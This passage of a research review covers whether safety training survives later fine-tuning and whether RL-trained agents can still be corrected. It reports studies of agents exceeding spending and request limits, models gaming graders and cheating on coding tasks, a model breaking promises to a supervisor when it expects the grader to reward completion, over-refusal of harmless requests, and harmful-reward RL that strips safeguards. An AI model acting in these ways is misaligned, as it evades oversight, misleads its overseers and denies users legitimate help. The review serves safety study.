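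Zhao and colleagues also found that the protection from early safety data did not always last this well. They trained Qwen3-4B on data from two earlier projects that introduce safety before SFT. The attack success rate was 7.3 to 7.7 per cent when half of the SFT examples concerned safety, but 14.5 to 17.3 per cent when none did. With Zhao and colleagues' own method, the rates were 5.5 and 7.6 per cent.

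Mid-training the 4-billion-parameter model took nine hours on four GPUs, but producing the data took three to five days. The mix of training prompts also matters, because a model trained only on harmful ones refused 88 per cent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 9.7 per cent when a quarter of the training prompts were harmful.

### Rewarding policies that stay safe when they change

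Another approach changes the objective of the safety training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which maximises the lowest average reward among all policies near the current one:

max_π min_Q E_{y∼Q}[ r(y) ], subject to KL( Q ‖ π ) ≤ ρ

π is the policy after safety training, Q is any policy that later training might reach, r(y) is the reward for answer y and ρ limits how far Q can move. The worst such Q gives each answer a probability proportional to π(y) · exp( −r(y)/λ ), so it shifts probability towards answers with low rewards. Substituting this Q and treating λ as a setting gives the objective

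J = − λ · ln E_{y∼π}[ exp( −r(y)/λ ) ]

to which FRPO adds the usual KL penalty. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Ordinary RL prefers the second because its average is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, J is 0.8 for the first policy but only 0.45 for the second, whose occasional bad answers are something that later training could amplify. As λ grows, J approaches the average reward and FRPO turns into GRPO.

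Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B for safety with either GRPO or FRPO, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Models trained with the two methods had similar safety scores at first. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or grade-school mathematics, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. The FRPO version of the Mistral model also kept more of its safety reward across 48 fine-tuning setups that varied in data, learning rate and use of adapters.

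These models stayed safe and still learned the new task. After SFT on mathematics, the Mistral model trained with FRPO scored 56.2 per cent on the new task, compared with 55.5 for the GRPO model. The difference in forgetting was clearest in a separate experiment without safety training. Two models that had learned mathematics by RL, one with GRPO and one with FRPO, both scored 73.0 per cent on a mathematics test. After SFT on code, the GRPO model scored 42.3 on that test and the FRPO model 64.5, while their programming scores were nearly equal, at 62.5 and 62.4.

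However, protecting safety training can reduce plasticity. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested a Llama model whose developers had trained it to withstand malicious fine-tuning. It fitted the general instructions less well than the other models did, and after the mathematics SFT its helpfulness score fell to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

FRPO preserved safety less completely when the later stage was also RL. The researchers used GRPO to make the Mistral models more helpful on 15,000 prompts, and all of them became less safe. Their answers grew longer, including those to harmful requests. Models trained with a smaller λ kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. None of these experiments involved tools or long agent runs.

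FRPO needs no extra computation, but it does require choosing λ. The derivation suggests setting λ to the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives values between 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked well in practice. However, ρ in the derivation applies to a whole answer, while the range from 0.02 to 0.3 is per token. Over an answer of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.3 per token adds up to 30. The formula is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee safety after fine-tuning of this size.

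FRPO also has a small disadvantage if later training barely changes the model, because GRPO starts with a slightly higher average reward. Developers who control the later training can combine FRPO with replay. Sabbaghi and colleagues had the model answer 5 per cent of the safety prompts again and added the results to the mathematics SFT. With this replay data, the FRPO model kept more of its safety reward than GRPO models did.

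## Can a model still be corrected after long RL?

Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent by RL for months, discovers that it ignores spending limits, and then trains it further with rewards for staying within them. The agent might hardly learn the rule and keep overspending however long this training lasts. It might learn the rule only in situations like those in the new training, such as short chats, and still overspend during long sessions with tools. Or it might learn the rule everywhere and lose it at the next update.

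Plasticity loss would explain only a failure to learn a correction, and that failure can have other causes, such as unsuitable examples. An agent that applies a rule too narrowly has still learned something, and one that quickly loses its corrections may be too plastic.

### Restoring safety in reasoning models

Latif and colleagues audited the training stages of OLMo 3, then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B tuned for reasoning. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B.

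Their method, ESPG, works without gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights and scores the copies' answers to harmful and harmless prompts. It then moves the weights in the direction of the noise that raised the score:

θ ← θ + α · g − α · λ · ( θ − θ_start )

In this formula, g is that direction, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back towards their values before the restoration. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, which produced more safe answers to reinforce. The researchers removed this prompt for the test. The values in the table are percentages.

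| Restoration method | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| ESPG without the pull | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

Latif and colleagues failed to correct the model with GRPO, but ESPG worked from the same weights, so the model could still learn the correction. If they had tried only GRPO, the model might have seemed unable to learn it. It is less clear why GRPO failed. The GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and generated 19,200 responses, while ESPG used 30 prompts and generated 90,000. GRPO may also have taught the model to be safe only when the system prompt was present.

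The researchers ran each method only once and used the same language model to supply the training rewards and judge the test. They also did not apply ESPG to Qwen2.5-3B. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show whether the reasoning training had made the model harder to correct.

The same safety training can have very different effects on two models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview on STAR-1, a set of worked safety examples. On a safety test scored from 0 to 1, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, while the Granite model's rose by only 0.02.

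Jia and colleagues attribute this to the data. The STAR-1 examples came from DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs had also trained the smaller DeepSeek model, and the smaller model predicted the examples' text better than Granite did. Granite was also safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve. RL with a safety reward made Granite safer than SFT did in most categories of harm, which suggests it could still learn.

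The choice of examples mattered just as much within a single model. A different safety dataset, SafeChain, left the DeepSeek model at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49. One correction can therefore fail on a model that easily learns another. The DeepSeek model had learned to reason from another model's answers rather than through its own long RL run, so its large gain doesn't show that models stay correctable after one.

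### Correcting an agent before and after it learns to break rules

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) started the same kind of correction from two different points. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on simulated workflows in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In one workflow, the agent completes computing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests, but it can get more done by exceeding the allowance, for example by spreading requests over several accounts.

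The safety training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward if the agent has broken a rule at any point. Compliance becomes the better strategy when

λ > V_violate − V_comply

where the two values are the highest rewards available with and without a violation. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 is enough in principle. Shen used a penalty of 1.

The original model broke the request limit in 13 of 48 attempts. It did so in 36 after training on task reward alone, and in 4 after training with the penalty from the start. Shen also added the penalty to a model already trained on task reward alone. That model still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for a copy that continued with task reward alone. Late correction also helped only partly in two other workflows, where violations fell from 43 to 31 and from 46 to 35 out of 48. Useful work stayed about the same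 or increased.

Plasticity loss would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. The early and late corrections used different test sets and amounts of training, and the late one had to overcome a strong habit, which GRPO makes hard to remove. If an agent breaks the rule in nine attempts out of ten, 43 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain only violations. In those groups the penalty lowers all eight rewards equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Only the task reward is left, so training favours the violation that scores highest on the task. The original model broke the rule in 27 per cent of attempts, so about 92 per cent of its groups would contain both violations and compliant attempts.

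The late correction could therefore be slow even if the network has lost no plasticity. SFT on compliant attempts would help check this.

### Corrections confined to some situations

Shen's early correction carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained with the penalty on two resource workflows were then tested on publishing results in a workflow where the approval rules changed midway. They finished without a violation in 57 of 64 attempts, compared with 34 for agents trained on task reward alone and 43 for the original model. When the new workflow also involved changing permissions, the figures were 36, 29 and 27, respectively. All the corrected agents received the penalty from the start, so the results do not show how well a late correction would carry over.

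Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) reported that standard safety training with chat prompts only partly corrected a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments used in the company's own RL training. The model behaved well in chat, but its misaligned behaviour persisted in agent tasks.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They taught it a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model first on documents describing the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with RL, using another language model to judge its answers.

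The trained models gamed single-turn tasks less often than the original model. One such task is to write a thank-you note after being told that the grader will count words like "grateful". But the trained models cheated about as often as the original on software tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In a test of agent behaviour, two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

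The models could clearly still learn. The constitution also included preferences for certain cheeses and American companies. The original model rarely chose these, but the trained models almost always did. Their training consisted largely of documents and questions, which may explain why the rule against cheating did not carry over to tool use. Yang and colleagues had more success with search agents by adding a safety penalty to the agents' own RL.

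### Models that track their grader

Whether a correction works might also depend on what the model expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

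The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had the grader rewarding completion, but only 9 per cent of the time if they had it rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Differences between percentages are hard to compare near 0 or 100, so Højmark and colleagues generally measure such gaps in log-odds:

gap = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

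For the promise task, this gives about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the gap changed little during the run, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four evaluations that the researchers examined more closely and uncertain in the other two.

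This makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose developers train the late checkpoint to keep its promises. It might learn to treat promises as binding, or it might learn only that graders now reward honesty. Either way, it would score well as long as it expected a grader to reward honesty. The copy that broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time would look largely corrected in an ordinary test, but its behaviour could change if it expected a different grader.

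Training in more situations may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in all of them. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work, in which alignment training generalised much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The experiment also provides some indirect evidence against a severe loss of plasticity, because fine-tuning on documents could still drastically change the late checkpoint's behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues did not measure how quickly each checkpoint learned, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

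### Corrections that later training undoes

A correction can disappear even if the next stage of training has the same aim. Khursheed and colleagues tested their models after each of the three training stages, which all taught the same constitution, including its rule about honesty. The models lied less after the first two stages, but after the third they lied almost as often as the original model.

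They then used RL to reward behaviour that the constitution forbids. In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, but also for refusing the same requests in plain form. The share of unseen rewritten requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60 per cent by then and roughly caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65 per cent.

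These models still retained the rules in some form. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the preceding reasoning argued that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same RL. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. In a separate experiment, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL, but they still gamed the single-turn tasks less often than the original model. The correction therefore survived better in situations unlike the later training.

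*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported that methods in which a model learns from its own attempts cause less forgetting than SFT. This advantage applies to forgetting as a side effect of training, and offers little protection when the reward itself favours the forbidden behaviour.

The form of a correction can affect how well it survives later training on harmless data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests and were then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions. Fixed refusal phrases wore off quickly, while refusals that explained why a request was harmful lasted better, especially if the safety training covered more of the response than its opening words.

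*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-stage experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Developers can therefore do safety training last, but the benefit lasts only until the model is next updated.

Using a larger model may not solve this problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which forgetting during repeated fine-tuning became worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the multilingual experiments, however, larger models kept their plasticity longer. Larger models could therefore learn a correction more easily but still fail to retain it.

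The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats repeated alignment as a problem of its own, because developers' rules and goals change over time. Leaving out an optional term for stored examples of past preferences, it writes the loss for an update as

L = L_new(θ) + λ · R( π_θ, π_old )

L_new measures how far the model falls short of the current preferences, and R penalises it for departing from its earlier aligned versions. The penalty can preserve old mistakes along with good behaviour. If the earlier purchasing agent overspent, R would discourage the new one from correcting this, unless the developers applied R only to behaviour they wanted to keep.

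Another option is to keep some of the rules outside the weights. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a safety classifier on one set of rules and then on a second. On one set of user queries, the classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 for the rules from each stage. It reads the relevant rules along with each input, so it has less to memorise and old and new rules interfere less. But it only classifies text, and two stages of training are weak evidence of what happens to an agent after ten.

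### How much safety training a longer run requires

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies the length of an RL run and then measures how much safety training each resulting model needs. The claim that long RL makes later alignment training less effective is therefore untested. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints, but they measured sensitivity to a grader. Shen compared early and late corrections, but did not match the amount of training.

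A team could test the claim by running the probe on saved checkpoints, with a safety correction as the new task. It would choose checkpoints with similar violation rates and count the updates each one needs before violations fall below, say, 5 per cent. Testing in both chat and agent tasks would also show whether the correction is too narrow, and testing again after an unrelated update would show whether it lasts.

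A highly plastic model may learn harmful behaviour as easily as it learns corrections. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that fewer than 100 steps of RL with harmful rewards bypassed most of the safeguards in the models it tested. Plasticity is mostly useful to a developer who controls all later training. But if the weights are public, anyone can continue the training, and methods that keep a model easy to correct may also make its safeguards easier to remove. Hardening a model against such training also has a drawback, as Sabbaghi and colleagues found with their Llama model.
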